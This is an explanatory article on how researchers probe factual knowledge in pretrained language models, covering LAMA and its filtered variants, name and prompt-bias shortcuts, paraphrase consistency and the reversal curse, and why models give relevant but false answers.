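# Shallow surface heuristics in pretrained language models and why they produce relevant but false completions

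## Factual completions and how they are tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words. Given the opening "The capital of Canada is", it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a likely word then completes the sentence. A completion that states something about the world, true or false, is a factual completion. Language models get many of these right, and their mistakes tend to resemble the right answer. When the sentence needs a city, for example, a wrong answer tends to be another city, often in the right country. One explanation is that the model relies on a surface heuristic, a rule that picks an answer from cues such as which words often appear together, what a name sounds like or how the sentence is worded, without using the full subject and relation. Researchers have debated this explanation since 2019, first for small models such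 as BERT and now for much larger ones.

Four endings for the sentence about Canada's capital show the different kinds of completion. "Ottawa" is true. "Toronto" is relevant but false, because it is the wrong city but has the right type and stays on the topic of Canada. "Lisbon" also has the right type, and is even a capital, but it has nothing to do with Canada. "Cheese" is irrelevant. A reader who doesn't already know the capital of Canada can rule out "cheese" but cannot tell "Toronto" from a correct answer.

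### What pretraining rewards

The first stage in building a language model is pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts that text better. Next-word models, such as the GPT family, work from left to right and predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Training minimizes the loss

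$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token that really came next. If a page in the training text reads "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", the last word adds about 0.1 to the loss when the model gave "Ottawa" a probability of 90 percent, and 2.3 when it gave 10 percent.

Masked models instead learn to fill gaps in text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15 percent of the tokens in each passage, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from 1953, inspired this method. Much of the early work on factual completion used masked models, although chat assistants grew out of models that predict the next word.

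Neither loss contains a separate term for truth. If another page reads "The capital of Canada is Toronto", training on it rewards "Toronto" just as training on the first page rewarded "Ottawa". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining text has no "true" or "false" labels, only examples of fluent language. A pretrained model favors true sentences to the extent that truth makes text easier to predict.

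Training can sometimes push a model to track truth even though the loss has no term for it. In the toy setting of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), neighboring statements tend to be true together or false together, as they might be in the writing of a reliable or an unreliable author. A model can then lower its loss by inferring which kind of text it is processing.

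Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how strongly training favors correct completions in another artificial setting. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that reproduced these frequencies would put half of its probability on the correct version. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters put 59 percent there, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct version. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct version got 43.5 to 48.8 percent depending on model size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the length of the completions. The correct version did gain an advantage over one false rule of a different design. Overall, training favored correct solutions slightly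 over random errors but mostly not over consistent ones, and a popular misconception about a capital city seems more like a consistent error than a random one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. They show that a model's error rate in producing sentences is at least roughly twice its error rate in the simpler task of sorting sentences into valid and invalid. Sorting fails for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, unless the training text states them. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, they expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict ordinary text poorly, which is what pretraining penalizes.

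This explains well why false completions exist, but it is less helpful in explaining why the false word is "Toronto", because the capital of Canada is a fact that appears many times in training data.

### Triples, cloze prompts and scores

To test models on thousands of facts, researchers take facts from knowledge bases, databases that store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The best-known public one is Wikidata. A person writes one sentence template per relation, and a program inserts the subject and leaves the object blank to make a cloze prompt. The model then ranks candidate words by how probably they fill the blank (Safavi and Koutra, 2021, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*). The usual score is precision at one (P@1), the share of prompts for which the correct object ranks first. P@10 counts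 a prompt as correct if the object is in the top ten.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested the larger version of BERT with prompts such as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ...". The correct answer is Florence. BERT ranked Rome first and Florence second, with log probabilities that both round to −1.8 (about one chance in six each), followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. P@1 checks only the top-ranked answer, so this prompt scores zero, just as it would if BERT had ranked "cheese" first. Telling a relevant but false completion from an absurd one therefore requires reading the answers.

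Some completions scored as wrong are not false. BERT completed "Gordon Scholes is a member of the ... political party" with "Labour", where the database had "Labor". It completed a statement that an English bulldog is a subclass of something with "dogs" instead of "dog". For the place where a Philippine television show originated, BERT's first choice was Manila, but the expected answer was the Philippines. Counting errors under P@1 therefore overstates the number of false completions, by an amount that can't be determined from the score.

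Petroni and colleagues also used only objects that are a single token, which rules out many names. BEAR, a test from 2024, avoids this restriction by scoring whole sentences. It fills the template once with the true object and once with each of several wrong answers, called distractors. For a next-word model, it adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each version and takes the version with the highest total as the model's answer. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) gives the example of comparing "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" with "Balach Marri died in Iran". This method works for both next-word and masked models, but someone has to choose a short list of candidates.

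### LAMA and the knowledge-base claim

Most of this research starts with LAMA ("language model analysis"), a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues built from four sources. Google-RE supplied birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia. T-REx supplied Wikidata triples for 41 relations. ConceptNet supplied common-sense statements, such as what ravens can do, and SQuAD supplied 305 reading-comprehension questions that the team rewrote as cloze prompts. The team tested six pretrained models without further training: two next-word models (fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL), two versions of ELMo, which combines left-to-right and right-to-left readings, and two sizes of BERT. All six ranked candidate answers from the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

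For comparison, the team included a frequency baseline, which ignores the subject and always ranks highest the object that is most common for the relation in the test data. They also ran conventional systems that had access to text. For Google-RE and T-REx, they used a relation extractor, a program that pulls triples out of sentences, and gave it the sentences that state the facts, plus generous help in matching names. For SQuAD, they used DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia.

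| Source | Prompts | Frequency baseline | System with access to text | Better next-word model | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 | 3.9 | 17.4 |

The scores are P@1 in percent. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, beat the relation extractor on Google-RE and nearly matched it on T-REx, where its top ten predictions included the right object about 60 percent of the time. The next-word models did much worse, but they were trained on 103 million words, compared with 3.3 billion for BERT, so the gap is poor evidence for comparing the two training objectives.

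Based on these results, Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models trained on ever larger bodies of text might one day replace knowledge bases that programs extract from text. A model needs no schema, the fixed list of permitted relations that a database requires, and people can ask it about any relation they can put into words. The researchers counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly predicted the missing object.

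According to *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a project called GPTKB extracted 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities from a language model in 2025. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles with no outside sources, then checked a sample of the claims. Evidence from Wikipedia and selected websites supported 68.4 percent of the claims and contradicted about 1 percent. For the other 30.5 percent, there was too little evidence to decide, so the check can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention among them.

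### A right answer does not show its route

Petroni and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to BERT's win on Google-RE. They cautioned that BERT might have won for the wrong reasons, because it could have learned to associate objects with subjects from co-occurrence, meaning how often the two appear near each other in the training text.

Suppose a model has stored nothing about Canada except that "Ottawa" often appears near the word "Canada". It will complete "The capital of Canada is ..." correctly, but it will also complete "The largest city in Canada is ..." with "Ottawa", which is relevant but false. The model would score perfectly on a test that contains only the first sentence. Yet it lacks a factual association, which is a stored link from subject and relation to object that still holds when the wording changes and supports further inference.

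The frequency baseline, which guesses popular objects without using the subject, scored 22.0 on T-REx, about two-thirds of BERT-large's 32.3. The totals therefore can't rule out that BERT got two-thirds of its correct answers the same way, but they don't show that it did. The scores for each type of relation are more informative. On relations where each subject has its own object, such as capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5 and the baseline 1.8, so repeating a popular object explains almost none of BERT's score. On many-to-many relations, the scores were 24.3 and 22.0, which leaves little for knowledge of the particular subject to explain.

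Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better template might draw out more. But a shortcut can raise a score just as a clumsy template can lower it, so a score may be too low for one relation and too high for another. Later critics found that names and templates give away many of LAMA's answers. Safavi and Koutra reviewed the dispute in 2021 and found broad disagreement over the nature of the knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. Some studies concluded that pretraining on text may be enough to give a model knowledge like that in a database, while others concluded that the result is not precise or robust enough. Safavi and Koutra noted that each study had set its own standard for what a model should know. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) repeats the objection about shortcuts for multilingual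 models, citing evidence that recall, heuristics and guesswork involve different mechanisms inside a model.

### From raw models to assistants

BERT in 2019 was a raw pretrained model. It had to rank some word first, whether or not it had learned the fact. The assistants people use in 2026 differ from it in training and use as well as size.

After pretraining, developers teach the model to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the usual method with InstructGPT. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by contractors, then trained it further toward the kinds of outputs that contractors ranked highest. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. An assistant can also decline to answer.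 On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time and was wrong on 26 percent. The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly (24 percent against 22), but it declined only 1 percent and was wrong on 75 percent.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this helps even with questions that need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the repeated phrase "Let me think." Accuracy on SimpleQA was still 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent when the model answered directly. Recalling related facts during reasoning helped further, though an invented fact there made a false final answer more likely.

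Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) updated the completion test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They cut Wikipedia passages off just before a fact's object and had 13 models supply it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed at the end. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of the facts in at least one of these ways. Yet without reasoning first, the two models failed to answer consistently on 25 to 33 percent of the facts when the questions came without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. A false answer from a model like these is therefore weak evidence that it has not stored the fact.

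Finally, many assistants can search the web, and an answer copied from a search result reveals little about what the model has stored. Tests of stored knowledge therefore turn search off, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does for its factual recall questions. Such questions remain hard. Artificial Analysis revised its recall benchmark in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy, and the highest accuracy on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 68 percent, from Claude Fable 5.1.

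## Recalling a fact, applying a heuristic and guessing

A model may complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" because it has memorized the fact, because a cue in the sentence points to Ottawa, or by luck. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) sorts completions into four categories. In exact recall, the model gives a confident answer from a memorized fact about this subject and this relation. In heuristic recall, the model is just as confident but gets the answer from a surface cue. In guesswork, the model gives an answer of the right type, but the answer changes with the wording of the prompt. Generic text is everything else, such as the next word of a story.

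| Kind | Right type of answer | Stable over paraphrases | Free of surface cues | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | no | – | – | "Nara also enjoyed success in the": singles |
| Guesswork | yes | no | – | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio (expected: Philadelphia) |
| Heuristic recall | yes | yes | no | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine (an invented person) |
| Exact recall | yes | yes | yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |

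GPT-2 XL is a language model from 2019 that predicts the next word and has 1.5 billion parameters. The team also built test sets for two sizes of Llama 2, which came out in 2023.

### The criteria and their thresholds

An answer counts as a factual completion only if it is the right type, such as a place after "was born in", and not a word like "the" or "with". The study covers seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and field of work, with at least five wordings of each.

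The team used an answer's stability across these wordings as a proxy for the model's confidence. For each wording, they looked at the model's three most probable answers. An answer counted as confident if it appeared among them for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. They left out answers that appeared for two, three or four wordings because they wanted to collect clear examples, not classify every answer.

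Three filters check for surface cues. The overlap filter checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The prompt-bias filter checks whether the template favors the answer regardless of the subject. It replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and checks whether the same answer is in the top ten. The name filter checks for a name cue, meaning that the form of the name hints at the answer. The model completes "[name] is a common name in the following country:" (or city), and the filter again checks the top ten for the answer.

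A filter can only show that a cue was available. The model may still have memorized the fact, so the team also estimated what each model could have memorized. For exact recall, they required a correct answer about a subject whose Wikipedia page scored above 1,000 in views for 2019. For heuristic recall, they used invented subjects, about whom there is nothing to memorize. These included 1,000 names in the style of a fantasy game and 200 each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese style.

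Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the filters miss some cases. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that no filter caught. For example, it assigned "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The model's exact-recall set contains only 1,322 prompts about 191 facts, so it depends heavily on the page-view threshold to keep such cases out.

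The scheme also has no category for memorized falsehoods. If a model had learned from inaccurate web pages that Toronto is the capital of Canada, its answer would be confident and might not depend on a surface cue, but it would not count as exact recall because exact recall has to be correct.

### The CounterFact audit

The case for separating recall, heuristics and guessing came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 to study where models store facts. Later researchers often used the 1,209 items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and they assumed that a correct answer meant a recalled fact.

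Saynova and colleagues ran their filters on the 1,209 items and found 510 where the model probably relied on heuristics. Of these, 335 were due to prompt bias, 155 to a name cue and 20 to both. Separately, they used page views to estimate whether the model had memorized each fact, which was unlikely for the 365 items whose subjects fell below the threshold. The two groups share 172 items, so 703 of the 1,209 (58 percent) fail at least one check. About 478 pass both, and the other 28 have no page-view score. Some of the 478 may still be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so it can't be used to test whether the model's answers stay the same when the wording changes.

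However, a cue could explain these 510 answers but may not have produced all of them. The team's own data suggest that many of the answers flagged for prompt bias didn't come from the template alone. The team added random noise to the model's representation of the subject and measured how far the probability of each answer fell. The noise should hardly affect an answer that the template alone produced. The filter had flagged 355 of the 1,209 answers for prompt bias, but only 59 of the 1,209 kept more than 60 percent of their probability. At least 296 of the flagged answers therefore depended substantially on the subject, unless the noise disrupted the whole sentence. This test can't show which answers came from name cues, because the noise also destroys the name.

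### Association or relation

Some behavioral tests can help distinguish a stored fact from a loose link between two names. A model that has stored the fact should give the same answer when the question is reworded, but a different one when the question asks about another relation. A model that has only linked "Ottawa" with "Canada" gives the same answer in both cases. Adding "not" to the sentence is an extreme way of changing the relation. A model that has stored the fact should also be able to work backwards from Ottawa to Canada and draw further inferences, such as which country's parliament a visitor to Ottawa can see.

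Calderon and colleagues turned some of this into a definition. For each question $q$ they collected eight responses and computed $g(q)$, the share of correct answers among those that were clearly correct or incorrect. Then, for a fact $f$,

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

$E_f$ is the pair of prompts that include the Wikipedia passage, and $Q_f$ is the set of four questions without it, two in each direction. A model counts as having stored the fact if it succeeds once, but a single failure is enough to count it as not knowing the fact. This standard is demanding, but the questions never change the relation. A model that strongly links a band and a club in both directions could answer all four questions about where the band first played without representing the relation "first played at".

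### The same question in other words

In 2021, language models struggled with even the mildest of these tests. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, compiled ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations from LAMA. ParaRel later supplied the wordings for the four-way classification. A model should, for instance, give the same answer to "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...". Consistency is the share of template pairs for which a model's top answers agree, whether or not they are true. The team measured it on the 31 relations that allow only one correct object per subject, and made the task easier by limiting the models' choices to objects that occur with the relation.

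BERT-large had the highest consistency, 61.1 percent. It got 48.1 percent of facts right with the original LAMA templates, but only 29.5 percent right under every wording. Consistency varied widely by relation, with 92 percent for capitals and 44 percent for owners.

Given three wordings about who developed or created iCloud, BERT-large chose Microsoft, Google and Sony, which are all technology companies but all wrong. This looks like guessing. For Yahoo! Messenger it chose Microsoft every time, which looks more like a heuristic. Both patterns are common among its errors. On facts that BERT-large got wrong under every wording, its wrong answers still agreed for 48.1 percent of template pairs, so many of its false completions were probably too stable to be guesses.

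Consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge. A baseline that always names the most common object for a relation is 100 percent consistent but 23.1 percent accurate. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to make the same predictions across templates, without its usual gap-filling task, consistency rose from 58.2 to 80.8 percent while accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 percent.

Wording seems to affect recent models' scores less on average. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on questions that stay close to the Wikipedia text and on natural rephrasings, and found no significant difference in the distribution of scores. The models may still be inconsistent on individual facts, because a model could score 80 percent with both wordings but miss different facts each time.

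### The reversal curse

Recalling facts in reverse turned out to be much harder. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and wrote sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. Facts about a further group appeared in both orders, so that models could learn that such statements are reversible. The team then trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and questioned it in both directions.

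When the training sentences about a celebrity put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of prompts containing the description. When the training sentences put the name first, it gave the right name for 0.0 percent of those prompts, and the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the set. Changing the model size, the training settings or the size of the dataset made no difference. However, models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so they are capable of the logic.

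This result is also hard to explain by simple co-occurrence. If training had merely linked Daphne Barrington with her film, mentioning the film should have made her name at least a little more likely, and it didn't. The model learned the link in one direction, from earlier words to later ones.

The team found a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When given those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, because the researchers could not see how often GPT-4's training text stated the facts in each order. Training to protect people's privacy may also have lowered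 GPT-4's score, although Llama-1 models without such training had the same difficulty.

The likely cause is the training objective. Training a next-word model on "A is B" adjusts its parameters to predict B from A, but doesn't require it to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model. After training on forward facts only, the weights that would lead from B back to A are zero, so the right answer has no advantage over the wrong ones. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, whose training involves filling gaps, scored about 80 percent on a task where Llama scored 0. According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), more text doesn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare however much text there is.

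### What a failed reversal means

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the failure but dispute whether it shows missing knowledge. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with six chat models and added multiple-choice questions. When the training text had given the name before the description, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they picked it out of four options 65 to 78 percent of the time (chance is 25 percent). They had evidently learned something that they couldn't produce without the options.

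Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the models could still be using co-occurrence to recognize the name among four options. They argue against this by citing other facts in the same training text, which put the description first. The same models scored 85 to 94 percent on open questions that followed the training order of these facts, but only about chance on multiple choice. Co-occurrence alone should have helped equally with both sets of facts. They propose that models begin their recall from names, which fails if the training text never led from the name to the description.

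A model can also fail a reversal when it has partly learned the relation. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the text said that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A. In the best settings, the models still answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95 percent of the time. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", whose answer the text stated, because that question requires recalling the names in the opposite order from the text. When the text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap between the two directions nearly disappeared.

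Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order causes the failure and that the models understand inverse relations. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker. Each test family consisted of only five facts, so a model that had linked A to B might often have produced the right name while making little use of the word "son".

The reversal curse is weaker in current models. Of the Wikipedia facts that GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9 percent from direct questions and 74 percent from reverse ones, and the difference fell to two points when the model reasoned first. On multiple-choice questions, all 13 models did about as well in reverse as forwards, or better. Calderon and colleagues therefore call the reversal curse a recall problem. But facts on Wikipedia often appear elsewhere in both orders, so these models may have learned many of them in both.

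A model that passes the test may still store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that restore reverse answers by having the model fill in missing words. With the invented celebrities, BERT-large reached 86.4 percent in reverse, but 0 percent if the training never hid the celebrity's name and so never required the model to predict it. The models' representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, which fits two separate entries better than a single shared one, although the tests would not detect a more complicated connection between them.

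Some reverse questions are also unfair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Conti was born in Florence" doesn't determine how to complete "The person born in Florence is", so a model that answered "Conti" would be wrongly treating the statement as reversible.

### When a heuristic is a defect

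Saynova and colleagues open with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and the answer "Sweden". A model may produce this answer by recalling where Lindgren was born or by associating her Swedish-sounding name with Sweden. Their criteria don't settle which. If the name filter flags the prompt, it can't go into the exact-recall set, and because Lindgren was a real person, it doesn't belong with the invented subjects used for heuristic recall. Testing an invented name that sounds equally Swedish would show whether such a name is enough to produce "Sweden", but not whether the model relied on the name for Lindgren. Asking for the town would help more, since her name doesn't suggest Vimmerby.

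A heuristic can be reasonable even if it sometimes produces false completions. Suppose a model has never seen Enrico Fermi's birthplace. His name suggests Italy, and Rome is the largest city in Italy, so "Rome" is the best single guess, and it is correct. The same reasoning produces a relevant but false completion for Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for whom BERT ranked Rome first, because he was born in Florence.

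An educated guess is useful when the training text never stated the fact. Pretraining rewards a model for giving Rome a higher probability than a small town in Norway, and a model that ignored the name Conti would predict text worse. But if the text did state Conti's birthplace, especially if it did so many times, answering "Rome" based on the name is a defect, because it ignores better evidence.

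However, a model can't always use a fact that appeared in its training data. If Conti's birthplace appeared there once, the model may not have stored it, and a guess is then the best it can do. Or the model may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models reason before answering, the models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For facts they had apparently not stored, the figure was at most 20 percent, and some of those successes may have been educated guesses. So when current models give a wrong answer, they often have better evidence stored.

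BERT's near-tie between Rome and Florence is a sensible estimate given only that Conti was Italian. It becomes a false statement when a program or chat assistant gives the top-ranked word as the answer without showing the uncertainty. GPT-2 XL did worse with Serok Nuvrome, a person who does not exist, ranking Ukraine among its top three answers for six different wordings of the prompt. Researchers take such consistency as a sign of knowledge, but here it apparently came from the name alone. Such heuristics also spread errors unevenly, since a model that infers birthplaces from names can be right most of the time and still be wrong about nearly everyone whose family moved.

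### A difference of kind or of degree

A shallow heuristic can be hard to distinguish from knowledge. Zhu and colleagues gave models prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names that never occurred in training. Accuracy stayed low until the training text contained enough families, and then rose steeply. A pretrained GPT-2 reached about 38 percent after further training on 30,000 families and 99 percent with 50,000. The steep rise suggests that the model learned a general rule, but that rule could itself be a shortcut, because the second sentence starts with one of the prompt's two names and repeating the other is always right. Zhu and colleagues accept that shallow matching may solve some of these prompts.

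The four kinds of completion also show different patterns inside the network, which again suggests separate mechanisms. However, Saynova and colleagues selected clear cases and dropped the ones in between, so the differences could come from comparing the ends of a continuum instead. Their results also varied within a kind, depending on whether the model gave its answer a high or a low probability.

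Whether a single completion comes from recall or from a heuristic seems better described as a matter of degree. A model's probability for "Sweden" can depend on both a memory of Lindgren's biography and the sound of her name. A rough way to measure the name's contribution is to replace her with an invented person whose name sounds equally Swedish and see how much of that probability remains. The more that remains, the more the name alone can explain, and if all of it remains, knowledge of Lindgren herself makes no difference to the answer.

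A shallow heuristic can also give the right answer where a model fails. BERT-large named Renault as the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss under two of three wordings of the prompt, although copying the first word of the subject would have given the correct answer.

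## Cues in names and in the wording of the prompt

In 81 percent of LAMA's questions about manufacturers, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat", so a model could answer them by copying part of the name. Other names suggest an answer without containing it. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked the smaller version of BERT for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It got Jean Marais right, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. All four wrong answers are languages, and at least the first two fit the sound of the name.

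### Taking the guessable questions out of LAMA

The team built a harder version of LAMA with two filters. The first deletes a question if the subject's name contains the answer, which removed 12 percent of questions. The second applies to questions about people, such as where they were born or what language they spoke. It works like the name filter of Saynova and colleagues, but it checks each part of the name separately ("Jean", then "Marais") and deletes the question if the correct answer is among BERT's top three predictions for either part. The remaining questions form LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names").

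| Relation | Questions deleted | BERT-base on LAMA | BERT-base on LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 81% | 85.6 | 31.4 |
| Named after | 75% | 61.6 | 5.0 |
| Native language | 58% | 72.2 | 45.8 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 23% | 21.1 | 9.8 |
| Capital of | 7% | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| Average over all relations | – | 29.2 | 20.2 |

BERT-large's average P@1 score fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. Scores also fell for later models with extra training on database facts. For example, *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists a drop from 28.8% to 20.4% for CoLAKE on the T-REx questions.

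The counts for manufacturers imply that BERT-base got about 99 percent of the deleted questions right. For the Fiat Multipla, it could have copied "Fiat" from the name, but it could also have learned who makes the car. The drops therefore don't measure how many answers BERT guessed, and the filters of Saynova and colleagues have the same limitation.

The deleted questions may also have been easier anyway because they were about better-known things, but one of the team's comparisons is evidence against this. As a remedy, the team proposed replacing each name with a vector representing the person or thing itself. With that change, deleting the questions lowered the score only from 29.1 to 28.2, so the deleted questions were hardly easier than the others once the name was gone.

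### Answers that the template favors

The rest of the sentence can also suggest an answer. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured this prompt bias in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by hiding the subject and having BERT-large fill the second gap in prompts like "[blank] was born in [blank]". They compared the probability of each answer with how often BERT gave it when the prompt included a real subject. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the 41 relations.

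Cao and colleagues also built a second test set, WIKI-UNI, which has the same relations as LAMA but uses every answer to a relation equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48 percent of the questions on average in LAMA and 8 percent in WIKI-UNI. BERT's predictions changed little between the two. The five answers it gave most often made up 58 percent of its predictions on LAMA and 52 percent on WIKI-UNI, and its accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent. They conclude that earlier scores mostly reflected how well the templates happened to match LAMA's answers.

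I think that conclusion is too strong.

A correlation between totals doesn't show how BERT reached any single answer, and a set with evenly spread answers contains more rare ones, which BERT probably knew less well. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, ran a more direct test. They found the answer each template favored when the subject was hidden, then gave that answer for every subject. With LAMA's own templates and only answers of the right type allowed, this scored 5.2 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for BERT-base with the subject visible. BERT therefore needed to see the subject for most of its correct answers, although the name alone may have been enough of a cue.

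Prompt bias does explain some false completions. BERT-base completed "Tuukka Rask plays in ... position" with "forward", but Rask is a goaltender. Xu and colleagues corrected for the template by subtracting one internal vector from another just before the model chose its answer:

$$\tilde{v} = v(\text{template with subject}) - v(\text{template without subject})$$

With the corrected vector $\tilde{v}$, BERT's answer changed to "goaltender", and its answer for the developer of iChat changed from Intel to Apple. Accuracy on WIKI-UNI rose from 20.0 to 24.2 percent, so the template had been keeping BERT from giving some correct answers that it could supply. On LAMA, where the answers that the template biases BERT toward are more often correct, accuracy fell from 37.1 to 32.4 percent. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 similarly gained 4.4 points on WIKI-UNI and lost 3.5 on LAMA.

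The effect of prompt wording complicates the view of a LAMA score as a lower bound on what a model knows. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised BERT's score from 31.1 to 39.6 percent by searching for better templates. But some templates that score higher have the wrong meaning. Cao and colleagues found that for the places where people worked, "x was born in y" scored 40 percent and "x used to work in y" only 11. After Xu and colleagues subtracted the prompt bias, templates from Jiang's search did no better on LAMA than the handwritten ones (31.0 percent against 32.4).

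### A baseline that ignores the relation

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, matched BERT's score with a method that has no access to the relation's wording at all. They used fastText, which learns one fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, whatever sentence it appears in. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. To answer a question, the method compares the subject's vector $\bar{e}_s$ with the vector $\bar{e}_c$ of each candidate answer and picks the closest:

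$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \cos(\bar{e}_s, \bar{e}_c)$$

The candidate list $C$ contains every object that occurs with the relation in the test. A list of cities, for example, indicates that the answer should be a city, but not whether the question is about where someone was born or where they died. If the lists for birthplace and place of death contain the same cities, the method gives the same answer to both questions.

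This nearest-neighbor search scored 41.2 percent on LAMA with a vocabulary of a million entries. BERT-base scored 39.6 percent with the same candidate lists, and the frequency baseline scored 22.0 percent. The search also outscored BERT-base on LAMA-UHN, 33.4 percent to 30.7, so its success didn't depend on the names that Poerner and colleagues had filtered out. Results were similar in nine other languages.

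Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may answer in much the same way, by looking for associated words of the right type. Similar scores are weak evidence for that, since the two methods could succeed on different questions. BERT also gave a narrower range of answers, using 85 of the 151 possible objects for an average relation, while fastText used 119. The comparison also favors fastText because the candidate lists already restrict answers to the right type, which BERT can infer from the template, and because fastText had a larger vocabulary. With BERT's small vocabulary, fastText scored only 26.9 percent.

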